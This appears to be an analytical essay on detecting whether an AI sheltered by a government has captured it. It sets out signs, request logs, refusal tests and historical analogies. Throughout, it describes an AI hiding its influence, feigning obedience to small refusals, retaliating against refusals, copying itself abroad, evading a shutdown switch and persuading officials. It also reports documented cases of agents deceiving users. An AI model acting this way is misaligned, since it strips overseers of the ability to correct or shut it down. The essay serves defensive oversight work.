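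*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Schneier on Security, reports that a law written entirely by AI passed in Brazil in 2023 and that judges in Colombia and the United States have consulted AI in their rulings. By about the end of 2024, a fifth of the staff in American state legislatures had reported using it. The essay concludes that AI already helps govern people but will not fully govern them any time soon.

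If this continues, handing work to an AI will do even less to distinguish a captured host from its neighbours. Which offices the AI takes over may matter more than how many, as with vacancies after a purge. A government that wants to save money would normally start with large, routine tasks such as tax returns and benefit claims, so it would be odd if people still processed these by hand while the AI approved its own chip purchases. But the offices that oversee the AI may have the most technically minded staff, who tend to adopt new tools first. An observer could check whether equally technical offices with no authority over the AI, such as the one that licenses hospital scanners, have also handed work to it.

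Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, how complex laws have become and how large a part AI plays in policymaking and the security forces. Legal complexity is a doubtful measure of AI's influence, since lawyers complained about it long before computers existed. Kulveit and colleagues also say it is an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

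### A country with no recorded failures

People outside the government can see failures that reach the newspapers, even though they can't see a ministry's logs. Niu used such reports to test part of the Chancellor Trap. If software and procedures increasingly absorb problems before anyone outside notices, countries with more digital administration should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures.

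Using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, Niu compared each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services with whether the AI Incident Database contained any incident for that country the following year. The database collects cases from news reports and other public sources. Niu used a statistical model that compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend.

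A rise of 0.1 on the index's 0-to-1 scale was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. This estimate is based on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a different model, which could use only six of the countries, the link was in the same direction and narrowly significant. Among cases with any incidents, the number per person had no clear relation to the index.

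A failure enters the database only if someone notices it, a journalist or investigator writes about it, and an editor adds it. A country may therefore have no recorded failures because its systems work, or because officials settle complaints before the press reports them. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would, and with ten countries, one or two could account for the result. The index also measures things like online tax forms, which have little to do with who drafts a minister's decisions. The result is therefore weak support for the Chancellor Trap. It does suggest that a host should get little credit for having no public AI scandals, and none if it censors its newspapers, even before considering whether the AI hides its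 failures.

### AI-written text in official documents

Outsiders can also look for an AI's writing in what a government publishes. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. They used documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, as a baseline for documents from 2024 to April 2026.

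Pangram flagged almost none of the text in the 2021 documents as AI-written. It flagged an average of 7% of the text in the 2026 documents from Chinese sources (margin of error 2% to 12%) and 5% in those from American sources (1% to 11%). These ranges are too wide to show which country's officials used AI more. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing.

The highest scores included 13% for China's internet regulator, 11% for its science ministry and 10% for *Military Review*, a US Army journal. Pangram detected no AI writing in the White House science office's releases, but the sample contained only five from 2026. It also detected none in AI-related entries in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules and notices.

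Atkinson and O'Bryan note that the American signal was strongest in publications that come after policy work, such as essays and research news, while the Chinese signal was closer to policymaking itself. The Chinese signal may be further from policymaking than this suggests, because the internet regulator's documents include news and commentary as well as rules. Both high-scoring examples that Atkinson and O'Bryan print from the regulator are essays explaining new policies, and explaining a rule gives an AI much less influence than writing it.

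Rewording can fool detectors of this kind, and they may do badly on unfamiliar kinds of writing. They also can't reliably distinguish a passage written by an AI from an official's draft that an AI tidied up. There is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram helped to fund the study, so repeating it with a different detector would be useful.

An average of 7% could mean that an AI wrote one document in every 14, or a few sentences in each. Neither would show who made the decisions. If an AI chose every fact and option behind a decision and an official wrote it up in her own words, the detector would find nothing.

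Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend checking a fixed set of sources every month and investigating any rise by interviewing officials or searching purchase records. They also hope that detectors will eventually be able to identify which model wrote a text. That could help outsiders discover that a state was sheltering a particular AI, but not whether the AI had captured the state.

### From reliance to steering

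A water ministry relies heavily on an AI if the AI writes every first draft, officials approve its work in seconds, and nobody remembers how to run the dam by hand. But the AI could still be dividing the water as the minister would want. To show that the AI is steering decisions, an insider needs evidence that its involvement changes them in favour of its own aims.

The minister could test this by drawing lots to decide which of her files the AI prepares and which go to staff working without it. Suppose that over two years she faces 20 decisions that affect the AI's supply of water, power or chips, and the AI and the staff each prepare ten of the files. She chooses the option that favours the AI eight times with the AI's files and three times with the staff's. If who prepared the file made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI's favour would occur about 3.5% of the time.

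The AI's files might also be more accurate. Engineers from outside the ministry should examine what each file left out. If the AI's files keep omitting facts that count against the data centre but show no such pattern on roads or schools, steering becomes a much better explanation. If the staff had underestimated how much cooling the data centre needed, the minister made better decisions with the AI's help. The engineers should also ask who else gained, because a company that owns the data centre would have the same interest in its water supply.

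Planted errors can serve a similar purpose. A supervisor might alter ten of the AI's recommendations to favour the farmers and ten to favour the data centre. If officials catch eight errors favouring the farmers but only one favouring the data centre, their checks are weakest where the AI has something to gain. They may not understand cooling systems, or they may have learned that questioning the data centre is bad for their careers. Private interviews could help establish which.

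If nobody left in a ministry can prepare a file without the AI, the ministry can't run the two-file test and loses one of its best ways of finding out whether the AI is steering it. It could still run the test with hydrologists borrowed from a university or a friendly government, provided they took their own readings from the river.

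## Whether the host can refuse the AI's requests

Outside hydrologists can show a water minister that the AI's files favour its own data centre, but not whether she can refuse the AI's requests for it. The most direct evidence of that comes from occasions when the AI asks for something its host would rather keep. A host that has never refused may be captured, but it may also be content with what the AI has requested, or the AI may have avoided requests it expected the host to refuse.

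### Power as a difference

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They obey, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them.

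Dahl measured one party's power over another as the probability that the other acts in a certain way when the first party intervenes, minus the probability that they would do so without the intervention. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over his reading is 0.98.

An approved request reveals little about how likely the host was to do the same thing unasked. Suppose the cabinet has a 90% chance of building a power line to the data centre if the AI asks for one, and an 85% chance if it doesn't. The AI's power over that decision is the difference, only 0.05. If the AI asks for the army's reserve of chips, the chance of approval may also be 90%, but the cabinet would hardly ever have given the chips away unasked, so the AI's power is close to 0.9. The requests worth studying are those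 that, like the one for chips, harm an interest the host is known to hold.

Dahl's measure covers every way of changing what people do, including honest argument. An AI could score highly by giving good reasons, so a high score doesn't prove capture.

The measure is also unreliable when the only evidence is a list of outcomes. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by influence, using their votes and the results. He realised that a senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and then voted the same way, would rank at the top without influencing anybody. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, an AI that predicts well what the president wants and recommends it would have nearly all its advice accepted, and people might come to believe it runs the country.

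To identify a chameleon, an observer needs to know who took a position first. Dahl gives the example of a company president whose officials always comply with his new policies, until an investigator discovers that the head of sales had suggested every policy to him beforehand. An insider could look for dated notes showing whether the host country's president favoured a dam before the AI recommended it.

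### Two explanations for a record without refusals

In the late 1970s many people in Washington thought that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had escaped Congress's control. Scholars who thought regulators were independent pointed out that Congress rarely held hearings on them and paid little attention to their budgets and appointments. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that Congress would behave the same way if it had complete control. An agency that expects to be punished for disobedience will do what Congress wants, so Congress will seldom need to punish it.

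Weingast and Moran developed the argument in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of anonymous study notes, they based it on the "law of anticipated reactions", the idea that people adjust their behaviour to the response they expect.

Files that contain only requests and approvals don't show whether the president or the AI is in charge. The president may be in charge, with the AI never asking for anything it expects him to refuse, such as access to his bodyguards' radios. Or the AI may be in charge, with the president approving every request because he expects it to let the electricity grid fail if he refuses.

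Weingast and Moran tried to tell control from independence by testing whether the FTC's work changed with the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer credit law and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before, and its average score on a scale of liberal voting fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. Weingast and Moran concluded that the agency had been following the subcommittee all along, and that the public clash in 1979 happened because the subcommittee had changed.

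A change of minister offers a similar test. Suppose the new water minister has spent her career defending farmers. If the AI has been asking only for what ministers would accept, it should now ask for less water or offer the farmers something in return. If it asks for as much as before and still gets it, the minister's views don't seem to matter much. An insider would have to check that the AI's need for water had stayed the same and that nobody above the minister had ordered her to approve.

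Terry Moe criticised this work in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, he argued that the theory showed how Congress could control an agency but only assumed that it did. Some of Congress's ways of controlling agencies also work poorly. If it cuts the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly, the agency will enforce the law even less. Moe also thought Weingast and Moran had overlooked President Nixon, whose appointees removed the FTC's patronage staff and made it an activist agency while Congress mostly went along.

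If the aims of a host and its AI seem to move together, a company or faction may be influencing both. Moe makes a similar point about Nixon.

### Keeping a log

An official inside the government can collect better evidence by logging the AI's requests as they arrive. Each entry should give the date, the exact wording, the official who received the request and anyone besides the AI who would gain from it. The log should also include recommendations that would benefit the AI, such as "the best site is beside the data centre", because they function as requests.

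Someone who doesn't know the government's answer should then rate how much granting each request would harm the government's interests, using the list drawn up before the AI arrived. Otherwise officials may decide that whatever they gave away was not very valuable. The log should also include what happened after the answer, as in these invented entries.

| Request | Cost to the host | Answer | A year later |
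|---|---|---|---|
| More cooling water in a wet spring | Almost none | Granted | Reservoir still full |
| Half of the army's spare chips | Delays a new missile | Refused | Army still has the chips |
| Authority to audit itself | Loses an independent check | Refused | Auditor's post is empty and the AI writes the audits |
| A power line that bypasses the national control room | Loses a way to switch the AI off | Postponed | A contractor has built it as "maintenance" |

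If the official read only as far as the third column, the host would appear to have refused two of three burdensome requests and postponed the other. By the end of the year, the AI had got what it wanted on two of the three. Czechoslovakia would also have looked independent to anyone who watched for only two days after it accepted the Marshall Plan invitation in 1947, before it withdrew under Soviet pressure.

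Human departments also fail to carry out orders, so a refusal that doesn't hold isn't always a sign of capture. For more than twenty years the US Congress has wanted federal agencies to make fewer improper payments, such as benefits for people who don't qualify. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, found that an agency's error rate tended to fall slightly in the years after its officials testified about the problem. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. An insider could compare the AI's record of compliance with that of the tax office or the navy, giving each the same time to comply.

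Recorded errors also tended to rise in the year of a hearing. Ban and Hill think this was probably because officials had started looking more carefully. A new request log could have the same effect, so a surge in recorded requests in its first few months may only mean that people have begun writing them down.

The log can also help show whether the AI punishes refusals. Suppose the power grid has a serious fault in 5% of weeks, and three of the host's four refusals were followed by a fault within a week. That would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. But governments are more likely to refuse requests for electricity when it is scarce. If all four refusals came in freezing weeks, when the grid has faults 30% of the time, at least three would be followed by a fault about 8% of the time even if the AI never retaliated.

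### Eight costly requests, all granted

Suppose the AI has made eight requests over three years that each required a sacrifice from the host government, and the government has granted every one. An observer can judge how surprising this is by looking at how the government treated others who asked for things of similar value. In the ten years before the AI arrived, the government refused 20 of the 50 such requests (40%) made by the army, its main foreign creditor and its closest ally.

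Suppose a free host has a 60% chance of granting each of the AI's eight requests, and each decision is independent. The chance that it grants all eight is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%. A captured host might be certain to grant them all. If so, eight grants are about 60 times as likely from a captured host as from a free one, which is enough to raise a 2% estimate of capture to about 55%.

If the AI is instead good at judging the cabinet's mood and asks only when the chance of refusal is 5%, a free host would grant eight requests in a row about 66% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the estimate rises only from 2% to 3%. The observer could not tell from the list of approvals which calculation to use.

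If the observer thinks there is even a 10% chance that the AI is choosing its moments, a free host's overall chance of granting all eight requests is about 8%, and the estimate of capture falls from 55% to 20%. The 40% may also be too low, because generals and creditors avoid asking for things they won't get. The government might have refused them far more often if they had asked for everything they wanted.

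The eight approvals may also come from a single decision. A cabinet at war might agree in one meeting to give the AI whatever it asks for until the fighting ends. The observer should then count the eight approvals as one, which is weak evidence of capture because this government granted requests 60% of the time.

The AI's informal conversations with officials can show whether it formally requests only what it expects the host to approve. Before requesting the chips, for example, it may ask a deputy minister how the army would feel about losing them. If it raised 13 possible concessions with officials this way and dropped five because they seemed reluctant, the host has in effect refused 38% of them, even though the formal log contains eight requests and eight approvals. Officials should therefore record these conversations too.

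Government staff should also record the proposals they decided not to make. If an engineer stops asking for a manual control room because she expects the AI to block it, there will be no record of a refusal. A private interview might reveal that she had kept a plan for the room in her desk for two years.

### Cannot refuse, dare not refuse, does not want to refuse

When a president approves giving the AI half the army's spare chips, the approval would look the same in the log whether he wanted to give them, was afraid to refuse, or knew the AI would get them whatever he said.

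A president who wants to grant the request should be able to explain what he gets in return, and there should be terms he would refuse, such as giving the AI all the chips for nothing. His officials can check whether he has turned down similar offers. But his explanation counts for less if everything he knows about the bargain came from the AI.

Fear is harder to establish, because the AI may never have made a threat. The president knows that it runs the hospitals' supply system and can imagine what would happen if it stopped. He might discuss the request only in a garden without telephones, or ask his generals how long the hospitals could manage without it. Like the energy minister whom the AI warned about the grid, he might have no way to check whether his fears are justified.

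If the president cannot refuse the AI's request to move chips out of a depot, his order to keep them there has no effect. The depot may accept instructions only from software that the AI controls, or its officers may no longer believe that paper orders are genuine. An insider could find this out by tracing one order from the president's desk to the depot to see where it stopped.

A host that is afraid to refuse the AI isn't necessarily captured, just as a government that gives way to a creditor isn't necessarily captured by it. Much depends on whether the host can make refusal less dangerous. If the AI runs hospital supplies, for example, a frightened but free government would quietly stockpile medicine, train staff to manage the supplies by hand and look for another supplier, and after two years it might be ready to refuse. If the AI gets every such plan cancelled, the host remains unable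 to refuse, and its fear has become part of the capture.

The host can also threaten the AI. *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight hearings influence agencies because they imply a threat of legislation if the agency does not change. Such a threat does little if nobody believes it. The same is true of the host's threat to cut the AI's power, and possibly neither side knows whether the host would carry it out.

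### Refusing on purpose

If officials find no refusals in the log, they could arrange one as a test. The best request to refuse is one that matters to the AI but that the host could safely grant later, such as a second data link to the outside world. Officials could withhold approval for sixty days, then check whether anyone had started building the link anyway and whether the ministers who supported the delay had come under pressure.

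Observers would learn much less from a refusal over something trivial, because an AI in control of the government could give way without losing much. It might even welcome the chance to look obedient. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% estimate of capture. A trivial refusal would hold 98% of the time in a free government and 90% of the time in a captured one, so if it held, the estimate would fall only to about 9%. A refusal of something the AI badly wants might hold 90% of the time in a free government and 30% in a captured one. If it held, the estimate would fall to about 4%, and if it failed, the estimate would rise to about 44%. A failed trivial refusal would also be alarming, but it would be rare even in captured governments.

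An AI that recognises a refusal as a test may comply until the test is over. Officials can make this less likely by refusing for a reason that would exist anyway, such as a drought or the end of the budget year, and by making some refusals permanent. They could also list 16 requests that they would be equally willing to grant or refuse, and draw lots to decide which eight to refuse. This would make it fairer to compare the faults that follow refusals with those that follow approvals, since otherwise the refusals might fall in freezing weeks and the approvals in summer.

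A test could also provoke the AI into doing what officials fear, even if it had been content with its position. In Goldstein's model of conflict, a party that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. If the AI takes a refusal as the first step towards a shutdown, it might cut off services, send copies of itself abroad or start working against the officials responsible, whom the test would have identified.

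Officials should avoid testing a refusal on any system that people need to stay alive, such as a hospital supply system, unless staff can take over at once. Where there is no manual backup, building one is safer and also informative, since the AI may have more reason to resist a backup than to fight over a data link. The officials who refuse also need the authority to do so. If a junior engineer is punished for ignoring an approved request on her own initiative, this may show only that the government punishes insubordination.

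Foreign governments can't run such a test themselves, but they can give the host a reason to refuse the AI. An ally could, for example, offer a large loan on condition that inspectors visit the data centre. If the host needs the money and has accepted similar inspections of its weapons factories, but still turns down the loan, that is suspicious, though it could also mean that the government has a secret weapons programme in the building.

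### Dependence in international law

International judges have had to decide when a foreign government dominates an armed group so completely that the law should treat the group as part of that government. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the contras, rebels who fought the Nicaraguan government in the 1980s. *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law*, a law journal article, reports that the Court accepted in 1986 that the United States had largely paid for, armed, trained and organised them. The article describes the outcome as somewhat questionable.

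The Court still would not treat the contras as an arm of the American government. According to *Nicaragua v. United States*, an encyclopaedia article that quotes the judgment, the Court inferred that the contras were partly dependent on the United States because, among other things, the Americans had chosen their leaders. But the evidence did not show total dependence, and there was no clear evidence that the United States had actually exercised the necessary degree of control.

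An episode in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment suggests why the judges wanted more than a list of supplies. The CIA gave one contra force a manual partly meant to moderate its fighters' behaviour, although it also included advice on "neutralising" local officials. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, testified that some commanders still thought the best way to win civilians' loyalty was to frighten them with murder and mutilation. A US congressional committee concluded that the CIA lacked adequate command and control of the whole operation.

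The Court used the same standard in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It found that the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica but had not been completely dependent on the Yugoslav state, which then included Serbia. One reason was that the Bosnian Serb leaders and Belgrade had disagreed over strategy, which the judges took as evidence of limited but real independence.

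To apply this reasoning to a sheltered AI, an observer compares the host to the contras and the AI to the United States. The host may rely on the AI for electricity, intelligence and weapons, which gives the AI the means to dictate policy, but the observer must still show that the AI has done so. If the host seriously disagreed with the AI and kept its own policy, that is evidence of independence, even if the host could not have lasted a month without the AI. The evidence is weaker if the AI had little at stake.

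A state can also be legally responsible for a single act by an armed group if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, even if the group was otherwise independent. Similarly, an observer can conclude that the AI controlled one decision about the border without concluding that it had captured the government. *State Responsibility for Acts of Non State Actors* responds to Griebel and Plücken, who argue that the Court was wrong to make complete dependence the only way for a group to count as part of a state in practice.

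The Court has good reason to set a high standard, because once it equates a group with a state's own forces, the state is responsible for the group's conduct in general, without proof that the state ordered each crime. A foreign ministry that suspects capture has less drastic options. If it puts the probability of capture at 20%, it might stop sharing secrets with the host, and it can resume if the next report is reassuring.

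Complete dependence is also a stricter test than the definition of capture. A government might run its schools and courts as it pleased while the AI won every dispute over electricity and weapons. Under the Court's standard, such a government would probably be too independent to count as the AI's instrument, even though it could no longer refuse the AI on the matters it cared about most.

Puppet states are usually easier to recognise than governments captured by an AI. After Japan's army seized north-east China, it set up the state of Manchukuo in 1932 under the last Chinese emperor, Puyi. Many of the ministers were Chinese, but Japanese officials held the key posts beneath them. An outsider could see that a foreign army had created the government and could count the foreigners who worked in it. With a sheltered AI, the government already exists and invites the AI in, and the officials who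 carry out the AI's requests are the country's own citizens.

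## Hidden signs, false signs and false accusations

Foreign governments could count the Japanese officials in Manchukuo, but they can't as easily see an AI's influence inside its host's ministries, so they depend on signs. An AI that has learned from books about captured governments would know which signs they watch for, and could try to get its way without a sudden change of policy, a purge or an ignored order. People who want to fake the signs can learn them from the same books.

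### Quiet versions of the main signs

An abrupt policy turn is probably the easiest sign to avoid. A government that has guarded a border province for thirty years could give it up over ten years, in steps too small to attract attention. An observer who compares each year only with the one before may notice nothing, so it helps to keep comparing the present with the record from before the AI arrived.

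In a captured government, critics of the AI can stay in office as long as they change nothing. The government may even point to an outspoken minister as proof that it tolerates doubt, and he may believe it himself. Observers can learn more by asking which decision he last changed than by counting how often he speaks.

Ministers can also keep signing papers and rejecting some of the AI's drafts, but the rejected drafts may all concern things that don't matter to the AI. It can likewise accept small refusals so that the log shows its host regularly refusing it. A lack of public scandals is weak evidence against capture if, as Niu suspected, digital administrations absorb failures before outsiders see them.

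This restraint is risky for the AI, because the ruler may die or the host may build a replacement while it waits. If the AI gives way whenever something important is at stake, the host is still in control, at least for now. An AI can therefore delay the signs of capture for as long as it is willing to delay getting what it wants, but by the time it acts, nobody may be able to stop it.

### Signs that are expensive to hide

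Bollinger and colleagues consider network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models the most reliable trace available today, because an agent that rents those companies' chips has to send its requests there. A sheltered AI may never produce this trace, since it can run on its host's own machines. But those machines need electricity, cooling and spare parts. The AI could reduce these needs by using fewer machines, though it could then do less.

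Suppose the host says its data centre uses 300 megawatts, and a foreign engineer estimates from the cooling equipment and power lines that it uses 450. The gap shows only that the official account is false, since the ruler might be hiding the other 150 megawatts to conceal a weapons programme. An official inside could go further by comparing the AI's description of its work with the electricity meter readings. Bollinger and colleagues rate such comparisons between an AI's explanations and its actions as highly valuable and moderately feasible.

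A working off switch is even harder to fake. If officials shut the AI down for a week, run the ministries by hand and decide for themselves when to restart it, then for that week the AI has given up the control that capture requires. It might still cooperate if it expected them to turn it back on, or if it had copies running elsewhere, so a drill is much less reassuring if it doesn't shut down the copies too.

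The people harmed by the AI's gains are also hard to silence. If water goes to servers instead of farms, thousands of families know that their crops failed. A censor can keep this out of the newspapers but will find it harder to hide the price of bread or the number of farmers crossing the border.

A lack of signs isn't evidence of a well-hidden capture if the signs are still more common in captured governments than in ordinary ones, though observers who suspect that an AI is hiding its influence may start to read it that way. Suppose observers put the chance of capture at 10%, and a sign appears in 5% of years in an ordinary government and in 30% of years in a captured one whose AI isn't hiding anything. Seeing the sign in a given year would raise their estimate to 40%. If hiding cuts the 30% to 10%, seeing the sign raises the estimate only to 18%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate only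 to about 9.5%.

Even if the AI suppressed the sign completely, a year without it would be only 1.05 times as likely under capture as otherwise (100% against 95%), and the estimated probability of capture would rise from 10% to about 10.5%. The absence of twenty such independent signs would be slightly stronger evidence, because an ordinary host has only a 36% chance of showing none of them in a year. The ratio would reach 2.8 only if the observer were certain that a captured host would hide all twenty.

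### What AI systems have tried to hide

The best evidence that AI systems hide things from people comes from ordinary users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for "scheming", which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's users or developers did not intend. The researchers used keywords to collect 3.4 million posts made on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, each with an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. One language model selected 183,420 of these posts, and another scored the strength of evidence in each from 0 to 9. After the researchers removed duplicates, 698 incidents had scored 5 or more. In some of these, an AI ignored instructions without hiding anything, because the study also counted behaviour that might lead to scheming.

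In one incident, a user asked an agent to start a different company's model. The agent failed and then pretended to be that model for seven hours. In another, a chatbot spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. In a third, a coding assistant asked a second AI to transcribe a video. The second AI refused, then agreed after the assistant claimed the transcript was for people with hearing impairments.

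Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, which can mean that the behaviour was minor or the evidence incomplete. Thirty scored 7 or 8, and none scored 9. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only by a factor of 1.7. AI systems may have misbehaved more often, but people were also using more agents and may have become better at reporting misbehaviour.

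Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that users can fake screenshots, and that people on X are more likely than most to work in technology. It is often unclear whether an AI was pursuing its own goal or had simply malfunctioned, especially in the most damaging incidents, such as database deletions. The researchers also don't know how many conversations went normally, so they can't calculate how often AI systems scheme. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the project had counted more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers.

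An incident enters the data only if a user notices it, which is the main problem with using the data to judge a sheltered AI. Somebody eventually saw through any deceptions among the 698 cases, so the cases can't show how many others succeeded. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a similar limit. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of these involved deception as well as overreach. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, but a case in which one had would be much less likely to reach the list.

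Some of this behaviour would matter a good deal inside a government. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent never ran them. In simulations by Anthropic, AI agents coached people to disclose confidential information and mislabelled transcripts in ways that shaped later outcomes. A host that let its AI sort evidence about the AI's own conduct would risk similar mislabelling. A hidden capture might require an AI to deceive a government for years, and nobody has yet documented that.

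### The ruler who sincerely denies it

An AI that can persuade officials has less need to deceive them, and an official who is convinced has nothing to hide. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

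The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still moved opinions about four points less than it did. In a separate experiment, an AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

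The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion followed the number of factual claims more closely than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

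A president differs from a paid volunteer in an online study. He knows he is talking to an AI, he may have held his views for decades, and he has aides who can argue back. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months. But a president who talks to the AI every night has no such break, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversation has a cumulative effect.

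The AI would also know the president's fears and habits, though earlier findings are mixed on how much this would help it persuade the president. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one experiment in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring made little difference.

If a friend asked this president whether the AI controlled him, he would say no and believe it, so a lie detector wouldn't help. He remembers the arguments that convinced him, and they now feel like his own reasons. A president whom nobody had manipulated would also say no. Because the denial is about equally likely either way, it should hardly change an observer's estimate of whether the AI controls him.

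The friend could more usefully ask what the president would have to learn to change his mind, and who apart from the AI has told him that the servers matter more than heated homes. She could also ask him to give the best case against his own policy. If he can't, or if he knows only the AI's version of it, he may never have heard the other side. His ministers could also brief him without the AI for several months. If he then returned to his old view, the nightly conversations had probably been sustaining the new one. If he didn't, he might have had good reasons for changing his mind, or the ministers might have been repeating what the AI had told them.

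### What insiders can and cannot testify to

An engineer in the control room may have seen the president's order to cut off the AI's servers arrive, and then seen the servers stay on. That is better evidence than any foreign analyst has. But she may tell visitors that everything is fine because she depends on the AI for her salary or her son's medicine, or because she thinks it reads her messages and is afraid.

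An insider who reports that an AI has captured the government could be honest but mistaken. Her screen may have shown that a safety system blocked an order when the president's office had withdrawn it. Other insiders might make accusations out of ambition. A deputy minister who wants his superior's job might call her the AI's puppet for approving a data centre that he had supported too.

People still in the country have more reason to understate the AI's power because they have more to fear, while defectors may exaggerate it because they need a visa, money or an audience. An interviewer should therefore separate what a witness saw from what she heard or concluded. An engineer can observe that the servers stayed on after an order to shut them down, but she may be no better placed than the interviewer to conclude that the AI runs the country.

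### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had worked on laboratories built into trucks that Iraq used to make biological weapons. The Germans would not let American officers question him directly, but they passed on what he said. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which gave him the code name "Curveball", circulated almost 100 reports based on his account.

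Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month and never found the laboratories. In 2011 Janabi told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The American government had other reasons for the war and might well have invaded without his story, but it was an important part of the public case.

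A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the American assessment of Iraq's mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on one source, Curveball. His hundred reports had made a single man's claims look like a large body of evidence. Another source, connected to an Iraqi exile group, seemed to support him, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled that source a fabricator in 2002 and failed to withdraw his earlier report.

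Satellite images contradicted part of Curveball's story, because they showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put the wall up to deceive them. The idea wasn't absurd, since Iraq had a history of hiding weapons, but it turned evidence against the story into a reason to keep believing it. Anyone who suspects a clever AI of covering its tracks could make the same mistake and explain away almost any evidence against their suspicion.

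### Checking a witness without the AI's help

If a foreign government hears from one engineer that the servers ignored a shutdown order, its own officers should question her, and at least one of them should have no stake in the answer. They should establish that she worked in the control room that day. They also need a second witness who learned of the event separately, since three officials who read the same memo are only one source. It also helps if the engineer can describe a detail that she couldn't have read about and that the officers can check.

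Her evidence also has to be checked through channels the AI doesn't handle. If the AI runs the ministry's email, telephones and archives, it could have written or altered documents that support her story or contradict it. Better evidence might include a technician's handwritten notebook, an in-person conversation or a bank record in another country.

Suppose the notebook shows that the minister's order arrived at 6:40 on a January evening. A neighbouring country supplies the data centre through a dedicated line, and that country's meter shows a steady 120 megawatts all night. Together with the engineer's account, this is good evidence that the order failed. The evidence doesn't show whether the AI, a frightened manager or a company with an interest in the data centre blocked the order.

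The foreign government also has to check its own tools. Its analysts may use an AI to translate the engineer's interview and summarise the files, and that AI could be another copy of the system they are investigating. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI that Chinese officials consulted about Agent-4 was already working with it. The government could guard against this cheaply by using a human interpreter and having a few analysts read the original documents.

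### Treating the AI as an insider

The AI has more access to the host's secrets than any human witness. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that the US government should guard against AI models in sensitive roles as it guards against insider threats among its own staff. American policy defines an insider threat as someone who uses authorised access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". Because this covers unwitting harm, officials can restrict an AI without deciding whether it has intentions.

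Most American insider-threat rules apply only to people, although AI models already work on classified military networks and the US military's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its job, then monitoring it continuously so that staff can block harmful actions. They also want the government to decide beforehand which behaviour will lead it to revoke a model's access. A host government would benefit from such a list, because officials who depend on an AI will be tempted to excuse whatever it does.

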